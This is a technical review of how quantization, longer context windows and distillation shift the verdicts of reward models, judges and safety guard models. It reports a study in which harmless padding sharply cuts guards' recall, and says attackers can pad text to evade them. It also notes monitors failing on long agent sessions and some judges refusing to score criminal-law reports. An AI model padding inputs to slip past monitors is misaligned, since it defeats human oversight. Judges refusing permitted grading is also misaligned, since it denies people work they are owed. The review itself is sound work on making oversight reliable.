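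Size is therefore only a rough guide to churn. Qwen2.5-3B has five times as many weights as the smallest reward model but had three times its churn under round-to-nearest. About 90% of Qwen2.5-3B's verdicts were inside the window. Before quantizing an overseer, its owner can check how many of its verdicts are close calls, which is a better guide to the likely churn than the number of weights.

### Re-scoring close calls

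If most changed verdicts are close calls, an operator could score everything with the quantized model and re-score only the close calls at full precision. The researchers tried this with a 0.6B reward model that chose the best of 32 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The 16-bit version chose a correct answer 81.02% of the time, and the round-to-nearest version 80.03%. They then used the 16-bit version to re-score any answer within half a σ of the top-scoring one, about a quarter of the comparisons. Accuracy rose to 80.82%, recovering 80% of the loss from quantization.

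This is a large share of a small loss, and both figures are uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.07 to 1.96 points for the loss and 0.12 to 1.52 points for the gain.

Re-scoring with the 8B reward model raised accuracy to 81.49%, compared with 81.77% when the 8B model scored everything. The researchers estimate that this roughly halved the computation needed for scoring. But re-scoring the quantized model's top few answers did 0.35 points better than using the margin to choose what to re-score, for the same amount of re-scoring. Starting with the 16-bit version of the small model also worked well. It was as fast as the 4-bit version on the researchers' hardware, so there was no reason to quantize it unless memory was short.

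### Confidence and position bias

When margins shrink, an overseer can become less confident without changing any verdicts. On the mathematics problems, round-to-nearest shrank the 0.6B reward model's margins by about 41%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this would lower the preference for an answer with a margin of 2 from 88% to 76%. If the operator sends every pair below 80% to an expert, that pair would now be included.

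Direct measurements of calibration mostly come from models answering multiple-choice questions, not from judges, and the results conflict. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that going from 16 to 4 bits raised a 0.6B model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 18.2 to 33.2 points, because its accuracy fell while its confidence stayed high. A 1.7B model's ECE rose from 24.0 to 28.4. Averaging the probabilities over four orderings of the options lowered ECE to about 9 points for both 4-bit models.

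In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found much less damage. They tested eight models with under two billion weights on five datasets, at 8 bits and at 4 bits (NF4), for a total of 80 comparisons. The change in expected calibration error (ECE) was clearly different from zero in 11 of them, compared with about 4 expected by chance. Six of those 11 changes were improvements.

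The largest increase in ECE, 15.4 points, came from a tiny model answering yes-or-no questions with accuracy barely better than chance. After quantization, its share of "yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%, while the true share was 62%. Once the researchers corrected for this bias towards "no", its ECE was 3.1 points lower than before quantization. A guard model could develop a similar bias towards "safe", and resetting its threshold might fix most of the problem.

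Earlier results are also mixed. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found only small changes in confidence, usually a slight drop at 4 bits. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that quantization improved calibration in some vision-language models and worsened it in others. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit GPTQ increased calibration error, and later work by Liu and colleagues showing that recalibration can correct quantized models.

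Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers read the models' answers. *Bits or permutations?* used the probabilities of the option letters. To measure calibration, Abbas and colleagues scored the text of each option separately, without showing the model the others. When they compared the two approaches, the measured effects of quantization barely correlated (0.10, when measurement noise alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.77). In one test, models had to pick a correct answer over a made-up one, which is close to what a judge does. Quantizing one model to 4 bits raised its accuracy on this test by 9.8 points under one approach and lowered it by 13.6 under the other.

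Abbas and colleagues found that when models answered with option letters, NF4 changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option, by up to 11 points. Five chose it more often and three less often. In a pairwise judge that answers "A" or "B", this would be a change in position bias. Its direction is hard to guess in advance, so the owner should run both orders of each pair before and after quantization.

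### Verdicts that depend on the batch

Quantizing to 8 bits generally causes less churn than quantizing to 4. But some 8-bit methods also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers, and this can make a model's choices depend on how items are batched. Servers process several items together in a batch to save time. When Abbas and colleagues tested an 8-bit method called LLM.int8(), rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the models' choices. In two of the six models, it changed more choices than going from 16 bits to 8 did. Adding blank padding to an item also changed some choices, even when the item was alone in its batch. The 4-bit method NF4 keeps its activations at 16 bits, and rearranging the batches changed at most 0.4% of its choices.

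An overseer with this fault could flag a conversation or let it through depending on which other conversations were in the same batch. Running the same batch twice would not reveal the fault, because identical batches gave identical answers.

Restarting the server can change verdicts too. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested two models built to make quick decisions. Switching to a 4-bit format changed 139 decisions in the first model and 136 in the second. Restarting the 4-bit versions changed up to 20 and 22 decisions, respectively, but restarting the first model at 16 bits changed none. Repeating the run only with the overseer as it was before quantization can therefore underestimate the noise, so anyone comparing two precisions should repeat the run at both.

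### Quantized guard models

Developers of guard models have reported reassuring results, but only as overall scores. Meta's *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) compares a compressed 4-bit guard with the 1B original. In English, the compressed guard had a better false positive rate and a better F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Its F1 was as good or better in five of eight other languages and worse in three. However, the compressed guard was seven times smaller than the original, and going from 16 bits to 4 would make it only about four times smaller. Meta must have changed more than the precision, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of quantization.

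*OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that a 14B guard quantized with GPTQ kept over 98% of its benchmark accuracy while responding 3.7 times faster. If the original were right 90% of the time, keeping 98% of that accuracy would make the quantized guard right 88.2% of the time. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how recall on unsafe content changed. Neither result includes churn. Given how much churn reward models with 1 to 3 billion weights had, a small guard would very likely have some too.

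### Social bias

Researchers have studied social bias in quantized models extensively, but almost entirely in generators. Many use BBQ, a multiple-choice test that describes an ambiguous situation involving people from different social groups. The right answer is that there isn't enough information, so picking one of the people suggests a stereotype. Other tests ask for free text, which a judge checks for stereotypes.

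Ferrara compared short tests with open-ended answers on Qwen3.6-27B, in versions from 16 bits per weight down to about 1. Results on the short tests barely changed, with the model refusing about 98% of directly harmful requests and choosing the unbiased answer on about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions. But an independent judge found stereotypes in roughly a quarter of its open-ended answers, which a developer who relied on the short tests would miss at any precision.

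It is still unclear whether compression made the open-ended answers worse, because the result depends on the judge. Qwen3-8B, a relative of the model under test, found stereotypes in 4.2% of answers at 4 bits, 5.3% at 2 bits and 7.8% at 1 bit. Claude Sonnet 5 found far more, but its rates of 23.8%, 26.7% and 26.6% showed little trend. On a second open-ended test, both judges found a rise between 4 and 2 bits. Ferrara treats the increase as provisional, although the paper's abstract calls increased bias the "principal side effect" of quantization.

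Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, did find changes on a multiple-choice test. They ran three models with 4 to 7 billion weights on 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, asking each question five times. Among the questions on which the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer, the 4-bit models gave it at least once on 2.2% to 5.6%, and the 3-bit models on 6.0% to 21.1%.

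Results on questions chosen for having no stereotyped answers can only get worse, so any disturbance would produce some of these cases. But the overall rate of stereotyped answers also rose, from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, and selection can't explain that. The claim that standard measures miss the damage is weaker. According to the abstract, perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by under 3% at 4 bits, but the paper's table lists rises of 2.8%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

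These results don't necessarily conflict with Ferrara's. He suggests that a model refuses harmful requests and picks unbiased options by wide margins because its developers trained it to, but avoids stereotypes in free text by only a narrow margin. A 27B model may have wide margins on BBQ where a 4B model does not. Nobody has measured those margins in both sets of models, so this is a guess.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that quantization can raise or lower measured bias, depending on the measure. In tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, quantization moved the models towards neutral. In generated text, it tended to make answers slightly more stereotyped and less fair, but it also made them less toxic. The effect also varied by model. With 4-bit weights from a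 method called AWQ, the bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 3.8 to 7.0 for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 2.2 to 1.6 for Qwen2.5 14B.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), the largest of these studies, helps explain the mixed results. It tested 50 quantized versions of ten models on 13 datasets. On two multiple-choice datasets, 13–14% of answers switched to a different option even where the overall bias score had not changed significantly. In one set of multi-turn conversations, 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased, as labelled by the guard model Llama Guard 3. The open-ended figures may be too high, because only 40–55% of the changes Llama Guard 3 reported on some of the open-ended datasets were real.

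As with reward models, uncertain answers changed most. On most datasets, 10–20% of them changed, compared with fewer than 2% of confident answers. Quantizing to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, while the 4-bit methods significantly changed 9–13%. Unlike with reward models, larger models were not consistently more stable.

Changes for different groups can also cancel out. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% while those about men rose by 7%. Significant changes did become rarer in larger Qwen2.5 models on one dataset, which asks models to recognise stereotyping or toxicity in a text, a task much closer to a guard model's job. A guard that screens for hateful content could still become stricter about one group and laxer about another while its overall recall stayed the same, so its owner should compare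 recall and false positives separately for each group.

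## Longer context windows

Extending an overseer's context window can change its verdicts in two ways, which need separate tests. The extension alters how the model processes every input, so the model may judge short items differently from before. It also lets the model accept long items that it used to reject or truncate, and the model may judge those badly.

### How developers extend a context window

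Language models read text through attention, in which each token draws information from other tokens and gives some of them more weight than others. To do this well, the model needs to know how far apart the tokens are. Many recent models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which group the numbers that represent a token into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position:

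angle = m · b^(−2i/d)

Here m is the token's position, i is the number of the pair, d is how many numbers there are in total, and b is a constant called the base. Pairs with a higher i turn more slowly.

If a model was trained only on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, its slowest pairs have never turned very far, and at position 30,000 they reach angles that did not occur in training. Developers therefore rescale the positions. The simplest method, position interpolation, divides every position by a constant. Going from 8,192 tokens to 32,768 means dividing by 4, so the token at position 32,000 gets the angles of position 8,000. But neighbouring tokens are then a quarter of a step apart instead of the whole step used in training, even in a 200-token question. An extension can therefore affect short inputs as well as long ones.

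A gentler method raises the base, which slows the slow pairs a lot and the fast ones very little. Another method, YaRN, rescales mainly the slow pairs and adjusts how sharply the model focuses its attention in longer texts. According to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), YaRN adds no new weights and works with or without further training, so an operator can just switch it on.

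Developers usually train the model further on long text. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the recipes behind many recent models. Qwen 3, for example, reached a context window of 128,000 tokens by combining YaRN with a higher RoPE base and a third method, and by training on data that was 75% long text.

### Effects on short inputs

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongReD*, extended Llama 3 8B from 8,192 tokens to 32K and 128K by raising the base and training on a billion tokens. They ran the original and extended models on the same texts and compared their hidden states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction. Changing the base for the 128K version lowered the similarity to 0.83, and the further training reversed much of that drop, bringing it to 0.94. For a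 262K model from another developer, the similarity was 0.76 before the further training and 0.91 after it.

Models that drifted further also tended to lose more of their score on MMLU, where the questions are short. On 17 short benchmarks, the 32K model's average fell from 55.2 to 51.0. Coding fell most, from 41.2 to 29.3, while general knowledge and reasoning lost less than 3 points. A judge with an extended context window might get noticeably worse at grading code and barely change on chat, but this is a guess, because the benchmarks test answering, not judging.

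As training on long text continued, scores on short tasks recovered for roughly the first 32 steps and then declined, which Dong and colleagues attribute to forgetting. Replacing half of the long text with short text helped on all four benchmarks in one experiment, but in their main comparison a similar mixture cut reading comprehension from 63.8 to 34.7. They had more success training the extended model to reproduce some of the original model's hidden states on short text, which kept 99.4% of the original's short-task performance with a 32K context window.

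A billion tokens is a small amount for this kind of training. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that trained on more than 100 billion tokens kept or improved some of their short-text abilities. An operator who extends an overseer's context window with little training should therefore worry more about losing these abilities than one who chooses a model that already has a long window.

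Well-funded extensions can also lower performance. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, compared the published short-context and long-context versions of Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The long-context versions consistently scored lower, although they had trained on more data. They also trained small models from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens with different window lengths. Accuracy on language-understanding and multiple-choice tests peaked at a window of around 2,048 tokens and declined at longer lengths.

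Their explanation is that a model needs to store less information in its weights if it can find the information in its context. When they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with relevant documents in the prompt, the models got better at using helpful documents but did worse with no documents and were more easily misled by wrong ones. Judges might have the same weakness, since a persuasive wrong answer is also misleading context. But the experiment varied the documents' relevance and kept their number fixed, so it isn't evidence about context length.

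*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing how a longer context window affects a judge. It extended the window of Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a judge model, from 32K to 128K, once with YaRN and once by fine-tuning on long text. Both versions improved somewhat on long inputs but lost significant accuracy on RewardBench, where the items are short. A third method mixed short judging examples into the training and then taught the judge to give explanations that matched its verdicts. With this method, Con-J's RewardBench accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 84.4% originally, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 81.5% to 78.1%.

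Even Con-J's nearly unchanged accuracy leaves room for churn of up to about 31% on short items.

No published test appears to compare one judge's calibration before and after its context window is extended. The model computes its probabilities from its hidden states, so drift in those states could plausibly change its calibration, but we can't tell from the drift alone whether the judge would become more or less confident. An owner can check for a change by running both versions on the same short labelled items and comparing their expected calibration error (ECE) as well as their verdicts.

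### Guard models on long inputs

A guard's stated context window is a poor guide to how much text it can judge. Developers often make guards and judges by fine-tuning a general model, and the result keeps that model's window even if the fine-tuning used only short text. Tang and colleagues note that two judges built on Llama 3.1 8B could accept long inputs but had never been trained on long data. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) observe in *LongGuard* that developers train and evaluate guards almost entirely on short text.

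Chen and colleagues took short texts with known labels from 17 safety benchmarks and surrounded each with harmless Wikipedia passages, producing inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. The padding adds nothing unsafe, so a perfect guard would give the same verdict at every length. They tested 13 guards in 15 configurations, running two Qwen guards in both a strict and a loose setting.

Unsafe recall fell by 50 points on average, from 73% at the shortest length to 23% at the longest. The share of harmless texts that the guards let through fell by only 1.3 points. The table shows eight of the configurations:

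| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | False positive rate, 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 18.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
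| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |

The small average change on harmless texts combines falls and rises in the false positive rate. In 11 of the 15 configurations, the rate fell along with recall, because the guard flagged fewer texts, both harmful and harmless. An owner who watched only false positives would think these guards had improved. In the other four, the false positive rate rose. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to outputs that they could not read as a verdict and counted as wrong. At the longest length, they could not read 40% of WildGuard's outputs as a verdict.

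Short tests would not have predicted these differences. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen had similar recall at 256 words, but at 4,096 words one caught 14% of unsafe texts and the other 80%. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found the same problem in monitors that read agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of its seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, with no sign of this in their short-session results.

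### Dilution and length

Padding makes the text longer and makes the unsafe passage a smaller part of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of texts by repeating each unsafe passage until it filled the required length, without adding any harmless padding.

Average recall across the 13 guards, with the Qwen guards set to strict, fell from 76% to 25% on the padded texts and from 85% to 68% on the repeated ones. Dilution therefore appears to cause most of the loss. Recall also fell with the harmful request's share of the text, from 73.7% when the request made up at least half of the words to 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. A 160-word request in a 32,768-word text makes up just under 0.5%.

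The repeated texts may understate the effect of length, though, because a guard that misses one copy has many more chances to detect the same content. Some effect of length alone would be unsurprising, since *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs lowered models' performance even when the models could retrieve everything relevant and the researchers had removed all distractions. The study covered five models and four tasks but did not test guards specifically.

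Recall also depended on where the unsafe passage appeared. In 256-word prompts, recall was 7 points higher when the passage was at the very beginning or end than when it was in between. At 16,384 words, the difference was 31 points. Padding on a related topic reduced recall by about 2 to 4 points less than random padding did.

Wikipedia articles are artificial padding, so the researchers repeated the test on six guards using real chat conversations, computer code and Chinese text. Recall fell by 41 points with chat, 35 with code and 33 with Chinese text. The researchers still inserted the unsafe passages, so these figures are not estimates of how much a guard misses in ordinary traffic. The test is fairly realistic for deliberate attacks, however, because an attacker can add padding to get past a guard.

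### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then measured attention inside six of the guards. A guard's verdict depends on its calculations at the last token of the input, just before it answers. The attention weights at that token add up to 1, so any weight on the padding leaves less for the unsafe passage. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5. This drop was much smaller than the 128-fold growth in the text, so the guards did partly keep their attention on the passage.

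Each guard's margin is its score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", and the guard flags a text when the margin is positive. In all six guards, the average margin on unsafe texts shrank as the padding grew, and some margins fell below zero, changing the verdict to "safe". On the repeated texts, attention to the unsafe content rose with length, and most guards' margins held steady or grew slightly.

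Attention, margins and recall all fall as length increases, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. After controlling for length, the correlation was still 0.65 between attention and the margin, and 0.83 between the margin and recall. The researchers say this does not prove causation.

The researchers' interventions are better evidence. On texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six guards caught 47.8% of the unsafe cases. They caught 70.2% when the researchers hid the padding, but 24.0% when the researchers showed them an equal amount of random padding instead of the unsafe passage. Shortening the input therefore helped only when the guards could still see the unsafe passage.

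They also increased attention to the unsafe passage in 5% of the attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights. They chose heads that consistently favoured unsafe passages over padding. An eightfold increase raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. These heads evidently matter but account for only part of the loss in recall.

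Guard training seems to strengthen attention patterns that the base model already had. At 32,768 words, the ranking of attention heads by their attention to the unsafe passage was similar in each guard and its base model, but the top 5% of heads held 8 to 20 points more of that attention in the guard. Fine-tuning on short text therefore carries over to long text to some extent.

### Thresholds and reference examples

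Lowering the threshold for long inputs could compensate for the shrinking margins, but only if unsafe texts still tend to score above harmless ones of the same length. *LongGuard* reports verdicts at the guards' own settings, so it doesn't show whether unsafe texts still tend to score higher.

For at least one other kind of guard, resetting the threshold would help little. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested a guard that needs no training. The guard compares a model's hidden state on a new text with its hidden states on 100 stored examples, half allowed and half forbidden, and scores the text by its nearest neighbours. With stored examples of at most 256 tokens, the area under the ROC curve for harmful content averaged 0.74 on short inputs and 0.55 on inputs over 1,000 tokens (chance is 0.5).

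The full guard dropped less, from 0.78 to 0.72, because it has a second component that reads only the first 256 tokens. The harmful topic usually ran throughout these texts, so the beginning was enough to detect it.

Much of the problem came from comparing long texts with short examples. When Ronchetti gave the guard longer examples for its longer inputs, the area for the hidden-state component rose from 0.55 to 0.72. Scoring the text at every 256th token as well and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.83. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

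An owner can also look for length effects without labels. In *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave language models two overlapping excerpts that ended at the same point, one longer than the other, and compared each model's probabilities for the next token. Across seven models, those with larger differences tended to score worse on a long-text benchmark (correlation −0.85). An owner could similarly have an overseer score an item with and without harmless padding, then compare the probabilities. Seven models is a small sample and none was an overseer, so this check is useful as a supplement to labelled test items at several lengths, not as a replacement.

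### Checking text in chunks

If dilution causes most of the loss, a natural fix is to give the guard less text at a time. Chen and colleagues split each input into chunks of equal length, ran the guard on every chunk, and flagged the whole input if the guard flagged any chunk. On texts of 32,768 words, the average F1 score of six guards rose from 40 to between 76 and 78, depending on the chunk size. Chunking slightly lowered the score on texts of 256 words.

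The difficulty is that every additional chunk is another chance for a false alarm. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability f, and its mistakes on different chunks are independent, then the false positive rate for a text of N chunks is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If the false positive rate per chunk, f, is 1%, a harmless text of 64 chunks has a 47% chance of being flagged at least once. To keep that chance at 5%, f would have to be about 0.08%.

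In the experiment, splitting texts into 512-word chunks gave a false positive rate of 14% on the shortest texts, which fit into one chunk, and 35% on the longest, which needed 64 chunks. With 64-word chunks, the longest texts needed 512 chunks and the rate reached 75%. The rate could be higher on ordinary traffic, because the researchers had already removed any Wikipedia passage that one of several guards flagged.

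The paper therefore recommends combining the two kinds of check. The guard first checks the whole text. If it does not find the text unsafe, it checks again in chunks, using a chunk size that worked well for inputs of that length. It skips this second check for lengths where chunking did not help. On held-out texts, this procedure raised F1 from 64.9 to 82.0, but it also raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. The guard had to process 1.44 times as many tokens on the shortest texts and 2.94 times as many on the longest.

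The gains varied between guards. Across five sets of long texts, the average score rose by 40 points for one Nemotron guard, 26 for Llama Guard 3 and less than 2 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, and did not improve for PolyGuard. It makes sense to measure how much recall a particular guard loses on long text before adding chunking.

Part of the improvement may also come from flagging more. Checking many chunks and accepting a flag on any of them is similar to lowering the threshold, and the study doesn't compare recall at equal false positive rates. An operator with a fixed limit on false positives would need a stricter threshold for each chunk, and would lose some of the gain in recall.

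Sharpening the attention of the heads that favoured unsafe passages also raised F1, though less, to 76.4. The false positive rate rose only to 21.9%, and the guard processed at most 1.76 times as many tokens. This method requires access to the guard's internals, so it won't work for a guard behind a provider's API.

Chunking also cannot catch a problem that appears only when distant parts of a text are read together. An agent might copy a password early in a session and send it to a stranger hours later, and neither chunk would look suspicious alone. Chunking has the same limitation when the task is to check an answer against a source document. On that task, Ronchetti found that using a separate text-embedding model to compare 256-token chunks with stored examples performed close to chance.

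### Judges and long text

Judges may have to read a long document that an answer refers to, or an answer that is itself long.

Tang and colleagues built a long-document benchmark with contexts of up to 128K tokens. Con-J, the judge from their extension experiment, picked the better of two answers 65.4% of the time at 4K tokens and 0.8% of the time at 128K. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers attribute scores below that largely to judges that failed to follow the required output format. After training with their full recipe, Con-J scored 73.9% at 128K.

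Other judges did better on the longest contexts than on the shortest. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 57.9% at 4K to 80.9% at 128K, and Qwen2.5-72B from 61.4% to 80.8%. The benchmark's mix of tasks changes with length, so these gains don't mean that long contexts are easier. In an earlier test, Qwen3-8B did about as well as judges with 70 billion parameters, so a larger judge isn't necessarily better.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, the main source of evidence on judging long answers. The benchmark compares each judge's verdicts with those of experts. Its answers include research reports, scientific surveys, stories, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews, and they average 9,250 tokens, compared with about 195 in RewardBench.

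The researchers tested eight judges, each with the question alone, with a rubric, with reference material, and with both. Accuracy averaged 56.4% over all 32 combinations, compared with about 50% for guessing between two answers. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.4%. The newest judges they tested date from the first half of 2026, so current ones may do better.

Reference material helped most when there was a definite answer to check. On long chains of reasoning, it raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%. Rubrics raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8%, but lowered it on the medical reviews and on the content of the surveys. Judges given both did slightly worse on average than judges given only reference material.

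The effect of answer length on judges' accuracy varied by dataset. The researchers sorted each dataset by length, split it into quarters, and compared four of the stronger judges across them. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of the six datasets. On the others it peaked in the second quarter, sometimes rose with length, or followed no clear pattern. A judge's owner therefore cannot assume that a drop measured on one kind of document applies to another.

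Some judges showed severe position bias. When shown pairs of creative writing pieces in both orders, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times for 78.7% of pairs, and Kimi K2.6 did so for 10.6%. On the medical reviews, the rates ranged from 21.1% to 55.6%.

A judge can also give a long answer a high score even if it doesn't answer the question. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences addressed the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

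A few judges refused to score reports about criminal law, and some prompts exceeded the judge's context window once they contained the answers, the reference material and the rubric. Both kinds of failure counted as wrong judgments. A longer window would prevent the overflows, but the judge would then have to weigh all of that material at once.

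## Distillation and judging without written reasoning

A large judge is often too slow or expensive to run on everything, so some owners distil it into a smaller judge, some switch to a judge that gives its verdict without first reasoning in writing, and some do both.

### How a student learns from a teacher

To distil a judge, a developer has the large judge (the teacher) grade a set of items and trains a small model (the student) to give the same results. The student can learn from the teacher's verdicts or from its probabilities. With verdicts, the loss on each item is

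loss = −log P_student(teacher's verdict)

This keeps falling as the student becomes more confident in whatever the teacher chose. With probabilities, the loss is

loss = −Σ P_teacher(v) · log P_student(v)

The sum runs over the possible verdicts v, and the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher gives answer A a 70% chance of being better. Training the student on the teacher's probabilities pushes it towards 70%, while training it on the verdict alone pushes it towards 100%, because the label "A" is the same whether the teacher was certain or nearly undecided. A developer who can't get the teacher's probabilities can have it judge each item several times, with some randomness, and use the share of each verdict instead.

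### Overconfidence and hard cases

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, argue that copying only the teacher's own outputs gives a student sharp but poorly calibrated decision boundaries. Their argument is about models that write text:

1. The student trains on text the teacher wrote, and the loss on each token is lowest when the student gives that token a probability of 1.
2. The student therefore learns to put almost all its probability on one continuation, even where several were reasonable.
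3. With probabilities this extreme, a small change in the input can move the student from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in another.
4. The student never trains on its own outputs, so nothing corrects the mistakes it makes once it departs from the teacher's text.

The usual remedy is a second training stage in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to it. This works only if both models split text into the same tokens.

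The second step of the argument depends on the data. If the training set contained many sampled verdicts for each pair, and 70% of those for a given pair were A, the loss would be lowest when the student gave A a probability of 70%, and copying would not harm calibration. The student becomes overconfident when it is trained on only one verdict per pair and fits it too closely, or when the teacher always gives its most likely verdict. Either can easily happen when building a dataset for a judge.

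The evidence that distillation makes judges overconfident is weaker than the argument for it. After distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 8B's score on questions with misleading changes to the wording fell from 56.9 to 2.6. Guessing would score far higher on these tasks, which include deciding whether a review is positive, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. Another model distilled from R1, built on Qwen3 8B, scored 65.6 on the same questions. None of the 46 tests measures calibration, and none of the distilled models was a judge. Overconfidence after distillation is therefore a risk worth testing for, but researchers haven't established how common it is in judges.

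A student can also get worse at difficult cases while its average improves. Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, cite earlier work in which distilling image classifiers raised average accuracy but increased errors on the hard classes. A small model can't copy everything its teacher does, and the closest copy isn't always the best model of that size. Hu and colleagues prove this for a case in which the teacher is better than every possible student. They propose correcting the teacher before distillation, using trusted scores on some of the questions.

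### Llama Guard 3 and its students

Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for guard models. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, they distilled Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B into six much smaller students. The teacher labelled about 97,000 prompts from public datasets, marking each as safe or naming one of seven kinds of harm. The students ranged from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to a simple model that counts words and letter sequences.

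The researchers tested them on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, with labels that did not come from the teacher. The scores below are F1 averaged over the seven categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one:

| Model | Parameters | Score, standard prompts | Score, adversarial prompts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
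| Llama Guard 3 1B (for comparison) | 1 billion | 0.545 | 0.598 | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% |
| Word counts | – | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |
| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% |
| BiLSTM | 4 million | 0.439 | 0.477 | 20.3% |

Qwen2.5, DistilBERT and MiniLM have almost the same score on the standard prompts, but MiniLM flags more than five times as many harmless prompts as Qwen2.5. The word-count model has the best score of any student on the standard prompts and the highest false positive rate. Both scores come from sets that contain only harmful prompts, so they don't measure false positives. The researchers chose many of the harmless prompts because they look harmful, so the false positive rates are probably higher than an operator would see in ordinary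 traffic.

Some of the divergence may come from using the same threshold, 0.5, for every model. DistilBERT caught 77.1% of the harmful prompts and Qwen2.5 caught 70.8%, compared with 73.6% for the teacher, so DistilBERT may simply flag more prompts overall. An owner who replaces a guard with its student should set the student's threshold to match the old guard's false positive rate before comparing recall.

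Only about 1,300 of the training prompts concerned self-harm, so a student could do badly on them with little effect on its average loss. To counter this, the researchers gave examples of rare categories extra weight, equal to the square root of the ratio of other examples to examples of that category, with a cap of 12. The weight for self-harm was about 9. When they removed the weights from TextCNN, its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196 and its unsafe recall fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. Its false positive rate improved from 16.7% to 9.0% because it flagged fewer prompts overall. This experiment used one training run of a weak student, but the drop in self-harm F1 is large.

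The teacher made labeling errors that a student could learn. It failed to flag many prompts in a synthetic dataset where every entry contains personal information, and it marked about 240 prompts as safe in datasets containing only harmful requests. The researchers corrected or dropped these labels, but this made little difference to the scores. The students also learned from a teacher that ran at 4-bit precision and read at most 512 tokens of each prompt. Good recall on short prompts is weak evidence of good recall on long ones, as *LongGuard* found for larger guards.

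### Preference for the teacher's answers

Judges tend to favour their own text, and a student can learn the same preference from its teacher's verdicts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, call this teacher preference bias. It occurs when the student picks the teacher's answer much more often than that answer is really better:

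P(student picks the teacher's answer) ≫ P(the teacher's answer is better)

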